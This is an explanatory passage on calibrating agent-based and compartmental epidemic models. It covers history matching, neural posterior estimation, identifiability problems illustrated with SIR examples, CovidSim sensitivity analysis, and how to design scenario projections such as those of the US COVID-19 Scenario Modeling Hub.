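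The forecasts did not improve steadily. The second forecast's score of 1,273 was partly luck, because infections in the model first rose too fast and then levelled off at about the right number. Asher and colleagues could update the parameters but not the state of the 800,000 simulated people, so every refit started again from the first day, and one set of parameter values had to cover both the spring surge and the lockdown. Restarting may also have counted the early weeks more than once, which would make the later forecasts look more certain than they should.

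### Emulators and history matching

An emulator is a fast statistical approximation of a slow model. Researchers run the model at a modest number of parameter settings and fit a curve through the results, usually with Gaussian process regression. This method assumes that similar settings give similar output, and it returns a prediction and a variance that grows with distance from the settings already run.

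History matching uses an emulator to discard parameter values that almost certainly do not fit. It does this in rounds, called waves:

1. Choose settings spread across the whole plausible range and run the real model several times at each.
2. Train the emulator on these runs.
3. Use the emulator to predict the output at a very large number of other settings.
4. Rule out every setting whose prediction is too far from the data.
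5. Choose new settings from what is left and go back to step 1.

For a parameter setting θ, the measure of "too far" is the implausibility

$$I(\theta) = \frac{|y - \hat\mu(\theta)|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{emulator}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{data}}}},$$

where *y* is the observed value and μ̂(θ) the emulator's prediction. The three variances allow for the emulator's uncertainty, the model's differences from reality, and errors in the data. A common rule discards θ if *I* is above 3.

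Suppose a city counted 100 deaths, with a standard deviation of 10 for counting errors, and the emulator predicts 160 for some setting. If the emulator's standard deviation is 30, and we ignore differences between the model and reality, the implausibility is 60/√1,000 = 1.9 and the setting is kept. More model runs near that setting might reduce the emulator's standard deviation to 15. If the prediction is still 160, the implausibility rises to 3.3 and the setting is ruled out.

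O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*, tested history matching on Covasim, using data from the Seattle area in the first half of 2020. The 2021 study *Controlling COVID-19 via test-trace-quarantine* had already fitted four parameters to these data, including the transmission rate per contact and the drop in transmission at work and in the community after 23 March. Its search took more than 100,000 runs of 30 seconds each, or nearly 35 days of computing time.

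O'Gara and colleagues started with 50 parameter settings and ran Covasim 25 times at each. They then used the emulator to predict the results for a grid of 40 values per parameter, or 2.56 million combinations. This took minutes, whereas Covasim would have needed almost two and a half years. After the first wave, 7.2% of the grid remained, and after the fourth, 0.8%. They then ran ABC on the remaining region, with emulators in place of the model. The whole exercise took 5,300 runs of Covasim, less than two days of computing at the same speed.

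The two fits also used different criteria. The original search collected 15,092 runs that matched the data, each with its own parameter values and random seed, and some of those values may match only with that seed. O'Gara and colleagues looked for values that fit on average, and their final 50 runs, all with new seeds, still matched the diagnoses and deaths. Relying on a particular seed is a problem for scenarios because once a policy changes who meets whom, the same random numbers usually fall on different contacts, and the seed no longer makes up for poorly fitting parameter values. When they simulated a rapid expansion of testing and contact tracing from June 2020, it curbed the epidemic under both fits. The new fit also produced a sharp spike in infections when the stay-at-home order ended, and the original runs followed the data more closely.

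The saving depends on the emulator predicting accurately at parameter settings where the model has not been run. Early in an outbreak, runs at the same setting may either die out or take off, and an emulator that averages the two predicts an epidemic that the model never produces. O'Gara and colleagues also set the variances for the model and the data to zero, partly because earlier Covasim runs had matched the data. This makes the test stricter, so it could discard good parameter values if Covasim differs from reality in ways those runs did not show.

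Bayley, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ABC*, made a more cautious change, keeping ordinary ABC but adding a machine-learning step that screens parameter values. On Covasim, fitted to hospital admissions and deaths in England, they obtained the same posteriors as ordinary ABC about 52% faster for the first wave of infections and 33% faster for the second. This speedup is useful, but a 69-day job would still take a month or more.

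### Neural posterior estimation

With all of these methods, a new dataset means doing most of the work again. Neural posterior estimation does the expensive part once, before anyone looks at the real data:

1. Draw thousands of parameter sets from the prior and run the model with each.
2. Train a neural network that takes a run's output and returns a probability distribution over the parameters.
3. Feed the real data into the trained network and draw from the distribution it returns.

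During training, the computer adjusts the network to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log q(\theta_n \mid x_n),$$

where θₙ is the parameter set behind run *n*, xₙ is the output of that run, and *q* is the density that the network assigns to θₙ after seeing xₙ. The more probable the network makes the true parameters, the lower the sum. With enough runs and a flexible enough network, the minimum is reached when *q* is the posterior. The network usually includes a normalizing flow, which starts from a bell curve and bends it, through a series of reversible steps, into whatever shape the posterior has. Rahmandad, Akhavan and Jalali (2025), in *Incorporating Deep Learning Into System Dynamics*, apply the same approach to system dynamics models.

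Mao and Deardon compared a neural network method with MCMC on simulated epidemics among 500 individuals. Training the network took 9 to 32 minutes, after which it returned a posterior in less than half a second. MCMC took 11 to 108 minutes for each epidemic. MCMC can therefore finish first when there is only one epidemic to analyse and every infection is recorded. The network is worthwhile when there are many datasets or when some infections are missing from the records.

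The results depended heavily on the data the network received. One version received only the number of new infections each day, while another also received the location and timing of each infection. Mao and Deardon tested how well each estimated the parameter for how quickly transmission falls with distance. With every infection recorded, the correlation between estimated and true values was 0.33 for the network with only daily counts, 0.92 for the one with locations and times, and 0.97 for MCMC. Even with the additional data, the network's 95% intervals were about two to three times as wide as those of MCMC.

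Real data bring a further problem, because the network was trained only on output from the model. For the foot-and-mouth epidemic, Mao and Deardon used 20 days of data from 1,177 farms in Cumbria, and both networks gave almost the same reproduction number as MCMC, about 1.9. But the network with locations gave noticeably higher estimates of the transmission parameters than MCMC did. To check whether this was ordinary error, they simulated 50 outbreaks from the MCMC posterior and repeated the comparison. Only one of the 50 produced a gap as large as the real one. They conclude that the real outbreak probably had features that the model cannot reproduce, and that these affect the network's estimates differently from MCMC's. MCMC is not necessarily right in that case either, since it relies on the same model.

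Economists face the same difficulty when conditions change after a network is trained. In *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, Zhang, Li and Tang (2026) update a trained network with a limited number of new simulations. They tested four ways of doing this on economic models and could recover the main features of the new posteriors, but no method was consistently the most accurate. The updates need a simulator of the new conditions, so they don't help if nobody knows how reality differs from the model.

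*Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* (2026), by the same three researchers, reduces the number of simulations needed for training. A second network produces artificial summaries of runs to add to the real ones. On a model of traders who switch between rules for forecasting prices, this approach needed 90% fewer simulations than the standard method and still got closer, on average, to the true posterior. The network that generates the artificial summaries limits their quality, and the results varied with the mix of real and artificial data.

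### Differentiable agent-based models

Fitting would be easier if we had the slopes of the output, meaning how much it changes when each parameter changes slightly. A computer could then adjust all the parameters in the right direction at once, which is how neural networks are trained. For a model made of smooth equations, software can calculate the slopes automatically by applying the chain rule to every step of the run.

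Random draws make it hard to fit an agent-based model using the slope of the outcome with respect to a parameter. Suppose that someone's risk of infection is 5% and the random number drawn is 0.08, so the person is not infected. Raising the risk to 5.1% does not change the outcome, so the slope is zero. The slope is also zero if the random number is 0.02 and the person is infected. The outcome changes only at the point where the risk passes the random number, and it changes there in a single jump.

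Chopra, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Agent-based Epidemiology*, replace the jump from uninfected to infected with a smooth curve when they calculate slopes, so an infection becomes a number between 0 and 1 that rises gradually with the risk. Their model, GradABM, simulates a million people in seconds, and they can train it together with a neural network that sets its parameters from several sources of data. One pass backwards through the calculation gives the slopes for all the parameters and takes about as much computing as a few runs. Estimating a thousand slopes by changing one parameter at a time would take 1,001 runs, and randomness would blur the small differences between them.

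These slopes are approximate because they come from the smoothed version of the model. A sharper curve is closer to the original model but makes the slopes noisier. The computer also has to store the intermediate results of the whole run for the backward pass, so memory becomes a limit with many agents and long periods. Modelers also have to write the model in smoothed form, including any rule that switches on at a threshold, such as closing schools when cases pass a certain level.

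A single best fit from such a search doesn't show how uncertain the parameter values are. Quera-Bofarull, Chopra and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian calibration of differentiable agent-based models*, use the slopes to approximate a distribution of parameter values. They chose a method meant to work even when the model is partly wrong, and it gave accurate estimates in tests on a COVID-19 model.

### Checking a method on known parameters

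All of these methods approximate the posterior, so researchers need to check how good the approximation is. Simulation-based calibration tests a method on artificial data whose true parameter values are known. ("Calibration" is used here as in forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain.) Researchers draw parameter values from the prior, simulate data with them, fit the model to these data and count how many draws from the posterior (out of 50, say) are below the true value.

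If the method is correct, all of these counts are equally likely, and after many repetitions their histogram is flat. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value often lies above or below all 50 draws, and the histogram is high at both ends.

Horii and colleagues used this to test two methods on a small model in which 100 agents move around a square and infect others who come close. The unknown parameter was how fast the agents move. A second version had two groups of 100 agents and a second unknown parameter, the chance that an agent jumps between groups.

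For the first method, Horii and colleagues built an empirical likelihood. They ran the model 5,000 times at each of many settings, counted the new infections in five successive periods, and used the spread of the counts to estimate the probability of any number of infections in each period. They then multiplied the five probabilities and ran MCMC. The histograms from this method were high at both ends. Those from the second method, ABC with 85,000 runs, were close to flat.

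Horii and colleagues think the main cause was multiplying the likelihoods of the five periods, which is only correct if the periods are independent. If nobody catches the disease in the first period because the first case has recovered without infecting anyone, there will be no infections in the other four periods either, so those periods add no new information. If the first period favours one setting over another by 2 to 1, multiplying the same evidence five times turns this into 32 to 1. They stress that the result does not mean ABC is generally better, since a more careful likelihood might have passed.

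The usual check in epidemiology would have missed the fault in most cases. Researchers typically run the fitted model many times and see whether the observed curve stays inside the band that covers 95% of the runs. Horii and colleagues did this with the faulty method on 100 artificial datasets, and the whole curve stayed inside the band in 80 of them. An overconfident posterior can still produce a band that contains the observed curve, because much of the band's width comes from randomness in the model.

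A flat histogram is weaker evidence than an uneven one, because a method that ignores the data and returns the prior also produces a flat histogram. Mao and Deardon's network with daily counts came close to doing this. Its histograms were almost perfectly flat even though it had learned little about how transmission falls with distance. Horii and colleagues therefore also used a score that penalises overly wide posteriors. The check also cannot show whether the model resembles the real world, because the model generates the test data.

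### Building agents from detailed data

The data for fitting are usually much coarser than the model. Asher and colleagues simulated shopping, work and school for 800,000 people, but fitted seven parameters to one series of estimated infections. The alternative is to build the agents from detailed data, which leaves less to fit. For Munich, Bicker and colleagues used 4.8 million trips from a transport model to set where people go, and Google mobility data to set the share of workplaces, shops and leisure venues closed during the lockdown.

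*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of the Austrian economy with millions of agents, including households, firms in every industry, a government and a bank. The numbers of people and firms come from the census and business statistics, and firms' production needs come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Many parameters come directly from the national accounts. A tax rate, for example, is the revenue from the tax divided by the income or spending on which people pay it. The modellers do not search for values that make simulated GDP follow actual GDP.

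They could therefore test the model against later figures for GDP, inflation, consumption and investment. They set it up with data for one quarter, forecast up to three years ahead, and repeated this from other starting dates. They compared the errors with those of two standard kinds of macroeconomic model. A vector autoregression predicts each variable statistically from recent values of all of them. A DSGE model, a type many central banks use, assumes that households and firms plan ahead for the best outcome they can get. The agent-based model was competitive with both, and Poledna and colleagues describe it as the first to achieve this.

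Competitive forecasts are a modest achievement in a field where simple extrapolation is hard to beat. But they are better evidence for a model than a close fit to past data, and few agent-based models have been tested this way. The test covers only forecasts, though, and Poledna and colleagues also used the model to project the effects of Austria's COVID-19 lockdown, which had no precedent in the data.

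Detailed accounts do not show how people and firms make decisions, so modellers have to assume some rules. In the Austrian model, for example, firms extrapolate from recent growth and inflation. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) extended that model with a housing market, households that differ in income and wealth, and new rules of behaviour. They covered all 38 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and fitted the model with approximate Bayesian methods. Its forecasts beat those of both the original model and a simple statistical extrapolation. Because they changed the rules and the fitting at the same time, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

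## Different parameters that fit the same data

A model can match the data closely with the wrong parameters. In the SIR example, infections grow at first at a rate of β − γ, which is 0.3 a day both for β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 and for β = 0.4 and γ = 0.1. If both epidemics start with 100 infected people in a population of one million, the two curves stay within 1% of each other for two weeks, and no health agency counts infections that accurately. But people stay infectious for an average of five days in the first epidemic and ten days in the second, and R0 is 2.5 in the first and 4 in the second.

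Suppose the government cuts contacts by 60% on day 14. With the five-day infectious period, R falls to 1.0, infections stop growing, and about 11% of the population eventually catch the disease. With the ten-day period, R falls only to 1.6 and about 65% catch it. Without the cut, the totals would have been 89% and 98%. The choice between the two parameter sets therefore matters far more for projecting the effect of the policy than for projecting an uncontrolled epidemic.

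Any pair with β − γ = 0.3 fits the early data about equally well. For a chosen R0, the pair is γ = 0.3/(R0 − 1) and β = R0 × γ:

| Infectious period | β | γ | R0 | R just after a 60% cut | Share who ever catch the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 days | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 5 days | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 11% |
| 6.7 days | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3 | 1.2 | 33% |
| 10 days | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 1.6 | 65% |

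Mattamira and Prosper Feldman (2025), in *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models*, used an SIR model of 1,000 people and found 100 parameter sets that fitted one series of cumulative cases about equally well. They then simulated a 60% cut in transmission one week after the first case. Depending on the parameter set, the cut reduced total cases by anything from a little to nearly 75%.

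Data from after the policy would soon show which infectious period is right, because by day 28 the epidemic with the ten-day period would have more than twice as many infected people as the one with the five-day period. But the government needs the projection before it decides on the policy.

### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine its value, assuming the model is right. It is practically identifiable if the available data, with their gaps and errors, determine it closely enough to be useful.

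In the SIR model, exact counts of infected people over a whole epidemic would determine both β and γ. The two curves separate as susceptible people run out, with one peaking at 23% of the population and the other at 40%. The parameters are therefore structurally identifiable, but two weeks of ordinary data are not enough to identify them in practice.

Some parameters are structurally unidentifiable, which means that even perfect data cannot determine their values. Suppose a model has one parameter for the share of infected people who go to hospital and another for the share of hospital patients who die, and the data cover only deaths. If 4% go to hospital and 25% of those die, 1% of the infected die, and the same is true if both shares are 10%. As long as hospital care affects nothing else in the model, the two shares cannot be estimated separately from any number of death records. Researchers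 can add data on admissions or rewrite the model with a single parameter for the product. *Structural Identifiability of Compartmental Models* (Meshkat and Shiu, 2025) reviews software that detects such cases and methods for rewriting the models. Structural identifiability is necessary for practical identifiability, which is the ability to estimate parameters from the limited, noisy data available, but does not guarantee it.

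Practical identifiability depends on which quantity is being estimated as well as on the data. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, studied how much researchers can expect to learn about eight common statistics of an SIR epidemic from counts of the infected. The counts often gave little information about R0 and the final size, but more about the initial growth rate and the timing and height of the peak. More detailed models tend to make the problem worse. According to *On Parameter Identifiability in Network-Based Epidemic Models*, Roosa and Chowell fitted a series of increasingly complex epidemic models and found that R0 remained identifiable in all of them but became more uncertain as the number of parameters grew.

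### Reported cases and the fatality rate

Another common trade-off is between the share of infections that health agencies detect and the share of infected people who die. Suppose a city of one million has reported 1,000 cases and 20 deaths, with no delay between infection and death. If the agency detects half of all infections, 2,000 people have caught the disease and the fatality rate is 1%. If it detects a tenth, 10,000 have caught it and the rate is 0.2%. Both versions give one death for every 50 reported cases, and they predict nearly the same reported cases and deaths until a noticeable part of the city is immune. But if 89% of the city eventually catches the disease, 8,900 people die at the first fatality rate and about 1,800 at the second.

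An antibody survey would be of limited help at this stage. Among 1,000 people tested at random, about two would have had the disease if the agency detects half of all infections, and about ten if it detects a tenth. In either case, a test with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly give about ten more people a positive result.

In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* (2022), Gallo, Frasca and colleagues fitted a model with nine compartments to Italy's official data, which covered only four of them: people isolating at home, hospital patients, detected recoveries and deaths. They started the search for the best fit from 500 random points and kept the 40 results that matched the data to within 1.4%. These 40 fits disagreed widely about the number of undetected infections. They concluded that this makes it questionable to use the model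 for choosing policies.

In a test on synthetic data from a simpler model, the true number of hidden infections was known. Least-squares fits gave far too many new infections without symptoms and MCMC with flat priors gave far too few, though both matched the visible data well. Switching to a Bayesian method, the usual remedy, therefore does not solve the problem by itself, because the posterior depends mostly on the prior where the data provide little information.

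### Tools for finding the problem

A likelihood profile shows the problem. With two weeks of data in the example, the profile for R0 would be almost flat from 2 to 4, so the interval would cover all four rows of the table. If a profile stays perfectly flat no matter how good the data are, that suggests a structural problem. Mattamira and Prosper Feldman caution that profiles depend on a correct likelihood and that looking at one parameter at a time can miss interactions.

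Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when the inputs change. In the example, raising β alone by 0.01 gives 15% more infected people after two weeks, which good data might reveal. Raising β and γ together by 0.01 changes almost nothing. Gallo and colleagues look for such directions systematically. For a small change δp in the parameters, the squared change in the measured curves is approximately

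$$\delta p^{T} M\, \delta p, \qquad M_{ij} = \int \frac{\partial m}{\partial p_i}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial p_j}\,dt,$$

where *m* stands for the measured quantities. The eigenvector of *M* with the smallest eigenvalue is the combination of parameter changes that affects the data least. In the early SIR epidemic, it is an equal increase in β and γ.

They also prove that measuring one more quantity, or learning one parameter from outside the model, can never lower the smallest eigenvalue. If contact-tracing studies show that people are infectious for about five days, only one row of the table is left. If that figure is wrong, the result will look precise but be badly wrong. The matrix also describes only small changes around one set of parameter values, and such local approximations can mislead even in simple nonlinear models.

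Researchers can also test whether a given kind of data would be enough to estimate a model's parameters. They simulate many datasets with known parameters, add noise and fit the model to each, as they do when checking a fitting method, and then measure how widely the estimates scatter around the true values. The result depends on the noise. Researchers usually add an independent random error to each day's data, which Mattamira and Prosper Feldman show makes the estimates look far too reliable. With errors of 10%, their estimates of the transmission rate had a standard deviation of only 1% of the mean, compared with 9.6% when they generated the data with a stochastic model. Independent errors average out over the epidemic, but a few chance infections in the first days shift the whole curve. In one example, the independent daily errors had to exceed about 80% to represent this effect adequately.

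### Sensitivity analysis of CovidSim

CovidSim, the agent-based model from Imperial College London that the British government partly relied on in March 2020, has 940 input parameters. In 2021, researchers examined how uncertainty about these inputs affects its projections. With advice from the model's developers, they varied 60 of them and kept 19 for the main analysis. They set a range for each from data or expert judgement, treated every value in the range as equally likely, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios combined distancing and school closures with isolation and household quarantine, but one reimposed the restrictions much sooner when intensive care admissions rose.

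They measured each input's influence with Sobol indices. A first-order index is the share of the output's variance that comes from varying one input alone. Three of the 19 inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one. One was the time between infection and becoming infectious. The other two, the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay before case isolation began, describe the policy and how people carry it out.

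The relative spread of the projected deaths was three times that of the inputs in the stricter scenario and twice that of the inputs in the looser one. For example, if the inputs had a typical standard deviation of 20% of their mean, projected deaths in the stricter scenario would have a standard deviation of 60% of their mean. The average projection for the stricter scenario was almost double the roughly 9,500 deaths projected with the model's default settings. In the looser scenario, the default run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but some runs with plausible inputs reached that number in under 200 days.

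These factors depend on the ranges the researchers chose. They drew the 19 inputs independently, although errors in estimated parameters tend to be correlated, as Zhao pointed out for system dynamics models. They also did not use data on deaths to rule out poor combinations. Doing so would probably have narrowed the range. But they held R0 fixed within each scenario, and varying it would have widened the range.

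A sensitivity analysis of this kind does not by itself show which parameters are identifiable. If an input barely affects deaths, death data cannot determine it, but this does not harm projections of deaths, except perhaps in a scenario where the input plays a larger role. The dangerous case is the one in the table, where β and γ each have strong effects that cancel in the data but not in the scenario.

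### Whether anyone can forecast the turning point

The most direct way to include this uncertainty in a projection is to run the scenario with many parameter sets drawn from the posterior, not just the best fit. Castro, Ares and colleagues (*The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, 2020) did this for Spain's first COVID-19 lockdown. They argue that nobody can forecast precisely when a growing epidemic will peak, or even be sure that a lockdown will make it peak.

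Their argument starts from the fact that while few people have caught the disease, the number infected grows or shrinks exponentially. In their model, susceptible people enter confinement at a rate *q* and leave it at a rate *p*, either because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. The reproduction number therefore doesn't drop at once. It slides from R0 towards a limit of

$$R_0 \times \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

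Infections grow more slowly as R falls, whether R eventually settles at 0.8 or 1.2, so a slowdown does not prove that the lockdown is working well enough. Data from before the peak are often compatible with final values of R on both sides of 1, and exponential growth then magnifies the difference. If people recover at a rate of 0.2 a day, infections fall to 30% of their level in the 30 days after R settles at 0.8, but more than triple in the same time if it settles at 1.2.

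Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools closed. The model fitted the data well, but in 26% of posterior draws the lockdown brought the epidemic under control, and in the rest it only slowed it down. Spain did reach its peak around 18 April, but this was not a fair test of the forecast because the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March. Once the peak had passed, the forecasts still drifted away from the data after about two weeks, and the projected date at which confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 ranged over about three months.

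They then repeated the exercise with error-free synthetic data. The true parameters meant that the lockdown would fail, but the fit to the growth phase still produced a 3% chance of success and a wide range of possible curves. They conclude that better data would not be enough. That is a little too strong in principle, because their fitting method still allowed for errors in the data. A method that treated the data as exact could have recovered the true parameters, although real surveillance data are never exact.

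The parameter values used for the synthetic data should also be treated with caution. They come from the fit to Spain and imply an R0 of about 20, several times the usual estimates for the virus in early 2020. The removal rate of 0.021 a day probably reflects how slowly patients came off the official list of active cases, not how long they were infectious. Castro and colleagues describe such parameters more generally as "effective" values that include the effects of whatever the model leaves out.

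Their result is compatible with the finding by Case and colleagues that the data are fairly informative about the timing of the peak, because Case and colleagues studied a plain SIR model, in which the peak comes when susceptible people run out. In Spain, the peak came from a change in behaviour, and the outcome was in doubt because R was close to 1. Small differences in control can have large effects. In an idealised example from the Santa Fe Institute, if measures multiply the reproduction number by 0.975 at each step on average, instead of 0.95, the epidemic lasts twice as long and typically becomes 3,000 times larger.

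Chance also limits the precision of forecasts, however good the parameter estimates are. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* considers outbreaks in which R is already below 1 and every parameter is known exactly. When R is above about 0.41, the standard deviation of the final size is larger than its mean. This result applies to small outbreaks, and chance matters much less once thousands of people are infected.

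Forecasts over a week or two are still possible, as are probabilities over longer periods, provided that conditions stay the same. Far from the threshold, even long-range statements can be made with confidence. In several Spanish regions, the posterior probability that the first lockdown would stop the epidemic was close to zero, which was useful to know in March. Castro and colleagues also conclude from the uncertainty that a government should not delay stronger measures just because growth has begun to slow.

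### When the model itself is wrong

A posterior covers parameter uncertainty (doubt about which values are right within a given model) but not structural uncertainty (doubt about the model's stocks, flows and rules). This is because every draw from it uses the same equations. In the earlier comparison, the same early growth gave an R0 of 2.5 in the SIR model and 5.5 in the SEIR model, and no range of parameter values from the SIR fit would show this difference.

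CovidSim had this problem as well. Even when 19 inputs were varied, neither scenario's range captured Britain's actual deaths well, and the simulated epidemic started too slowly in both. Part of the mismatch arose because real policy did not follow the rules in the simulation. But varying the 19 inputs, over any ranges, cannot make up for a process that the code leaves out.

A good fit does not show that a model's structure is right. Castro and colleagues mention a study in which an SIR model reproduced the data from Wuhan better than an SEIR model, even though people with COVID-19 go through a latent period. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, generated data from a model in which people reduce their contacts as deaths rise, then fitted a standard SEIR model without that response. The SEIR model could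 fit well early in the epidemic, but it made large errors after the first peak. More data cannot correct this kind of error, so the modeller has to change the assumption that causes it.

More data can make a wrong model look better than it is. *Bayesian Analysis for Inference of an Emerging Epidemic* models the spread of citrus canker, a tree disease, through urban areas. With three months of data, the model's predictions had very wide intervals but followed the general trend. As more data came in, the intervals narrowed, but the predictions increasingly overshot the real epidemic because the model assumed a constant transmission rate while the spread was slowing. The researchers added a parameter for a steady decline in transmission, but monthly fluctuations hid the trend. They could not estimate the decline reliably until they had a year of data, and by then the epidemic had already slowed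 considerably.

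## What a scenario projection claims and how it is built

Researchers modelling citrus canker assumed a constant transmission rate, and the real epidemic slowed down. Their prediction was wrong as a forecast, but it could still have been right as a scenario projection for a constant rate, because the rate did not stay constant. Anyone judging the prediction therefore has to know which one the modellers meant.

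### Forecasts, projections and counterfactuals

A scenario projection takes some conditions as given and covers only the remaining uncertainty, whereas a forecast covers every source of uncertainty, including what the government will do. A projection can include probabilities, but Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) stress in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* that these are valid only under the scenario, and that the scenario itself has no probability attached.

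In the running example of a city of one million with an R0 of 2.5, the government is considering a lasting 30% cut in contacts from day 14. The model projects that 89% of people eventually catch the disease without the cut and about 71% with it. Turning these two scenario projections into a forecast requires the probability that the government makes the cut. At 50%, the forecast is an even chance of 89% or 71%, with an average of 80%. If a minister then announces the cut and the probability rises to 90%, the average drops to 73%, but the two projections stay the same.

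*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) argues that any set of projections can become a forecast in this way if the scenarios together cover the full range of uncertainty and each has a weight. Two scenarios would rarely be enough. The government might cut contacts by 60%, or give up after a month, and the forecast would need weights for those cases too. An epidemiological model cannot supply these weights, because they depend on politics.

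A counterfactual is a scenario projection for the past. If the government makes the cut and 71% catch the disease, the 89% becomes a counterfactual, and the claim that the policy spared about 180,000 people depends on it. Nobody can ever observe that number. (Runge and colleagues also use the word for a future that nobody expects, such as the scenario without vaccines that American modellers ran in December 2020, when a vaccine already had approval.)

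### Turning a policy into parameters

Building a projection usually involves five steps:

1. Choose a baseline, such as no policy or the policies now in force.
2. Translate the new policy into parameter changes, with a size, a start date, a phase-in, an end date and a level of compliance.
3. Keep everything else as it was in the baseline.
4. Run the baseline and the policy with each of many parameter sets from the posterior.
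5. Report the difference between them.

The second step involves the most judgement. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) did it for Britain and the United States with CovidSim in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, widely known as Report 9. For the policy "people with symptoms stay at home for seven days", they assumed that 70% comply and that these people cut their contacts outside the household by 75%, which makes an average cut of about 53%. They also assumed that only two thirds of infected people have symptoms clear enough for them to isolate, so the average cut across everyone infected is about 35%, and it begins only after symptoms appear.

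Some policies reduce contacts in one place and raise them in another. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that closing schools raises contacts at home by 50% in families with students, and contacts in the community by 25%. They assumed that distancing by the whole population cuts community contacts by 75% and workplace contacts by 25%, leaves school contacts unchanged and raises household contacts by 25%. In their model, about a third of transmission happens at home, a third at school or work and a third in the community. By simple proportion, distancing by the whole population therefore removes only about a fifth of transmission, which fits their conclusion that no single measure would be enough.

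The timing of an intervention can matter as much as its size. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) projected what would happen in West Africa if the share of patients in treatment units rose in steps from 10% to 70% over 90 days. If the increase began on 23 September 2014, the epidemic would peak at 1,335 new cases a day. If it began a month later, the peak would be 4,178. With a two-month delay, there would be 10,184 new cases on 20 January 2015, the last day of the run.

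In the running example, the lasting 30% cut reduces the peak from 23% of the population on day 32 to 11% on day 43. Ending a cut early changes the result a great deal:

| Policy from day 14 | Largest share infected at once | Share who ever catch the disease |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 23% | 89% |
| 30% cut, lasting | 11% | 71% |
| 30% cut, lifted after 30 days | 14% | 85% |
| 60% cut, lasting | 0.7% | 11% |
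| 60% cut, lifted after 90 days | 18% | 87% |

When the government lifts the 30% cut on day 44, infections have just stopped growing. R jumps from just under 1 to 1.4, and infections start to climb again. The rebound after the 60% cut is much larger. Only about 0.2% of the population is infected when that cut ends, but 91% is still susceptible, so R goes back to about 2.3. A 30% cut over the same 90 days would do better (72% ever infected), because the epidemic would be almost over by the time the cut ended. The better a temporary policy suppresses infections, the larger the later epidemic, unless a vaccine arrives in between. Ferguson and colleagues found the same pattern in a far more detailed model.

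Keeping everything else fixed is also an assumption. Ferguson and colleagues, for instance, did not count the nurses and doctors who would have to stay home with their children when schools closed.

The previous section's four parameter sets, with infectious periods from 3.3 to 10 days, illustrate the fourth step. Without a policy, between 80% and 98% of people catch the disease, depending on the set. With a lasting 30% cut, between 52% and 93% do. The cut helps in every set, by 28 percentage points at the shortest infectious period and by less than 6 at the longest. The two ranges overlap because the sets differ, so the overlap doesn't mean that the policy might have no effect. Runge and colleagues recommend comparing results with and without a policy under the same parameters wherever possible. This is harder in an agent-based model, where a policy changes which contacts the random numbers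 apply to.

### Two levels on two axes

Since December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has asked several modelling teams to project the same scenarios several months ahead. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one factor with two levels of another. In September 2021, the factors were whether to vaccinate children aged 5 to 11 and whether a new variant would appear. Comparing the scenarios with and without child vaccination gives the projected benefit of the policy. Making this comparison both with and without the variant shows whether the advice on vaccination depends on the variant appearing, which the government cannot control.

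Six of the hub's first 17 rounds crossed a decision with an uncertainty like this. Three crossed or combined decisions only, and eight varied only factors outside anyone's control, such as how fast immunity wanes. Runge and colleagues found that the better policy did not change with the uncertain factor in any of the six. That should reassure decision makers, but Runge and colleagues point out that it may also mean the designers had picked uncertainties that did not matter much for the decision.

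The designers chose levels for each uncertain factor, or axis, to bracket the true value, for instance by assuming that vaccine coverage would reach 70% in one scenario and 80% in the other. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 rounds of projections and could check 19 of the 28 axes against later data. For 14 of those 19, the chosen levels bracketed the true value for most of the period. They could not check the axes for restrictions such as masks and distancing, because nobody had measured how much these changed.

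The outcome can fall outside the projections even when the scenarios bracket the true inputs, because it also depends on factors that the scenarios don't vary. Two rounds of projections in the summer of 2021 bracketed the transmissibility of the Delta variant but missed the size of its wave.

With only four scenarios, designers sometimes have to merge factors. The second round concerned distancing, masks and vaccine supply, which would have made eight combinations. The hub ran only the most optimistic and most pessimistic combinations, so nobody could tell from the results which of the three measures mattered. More scenarios would mean more work for the teams, and designing a round already took a median of 32.5 days.

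### Combining several models

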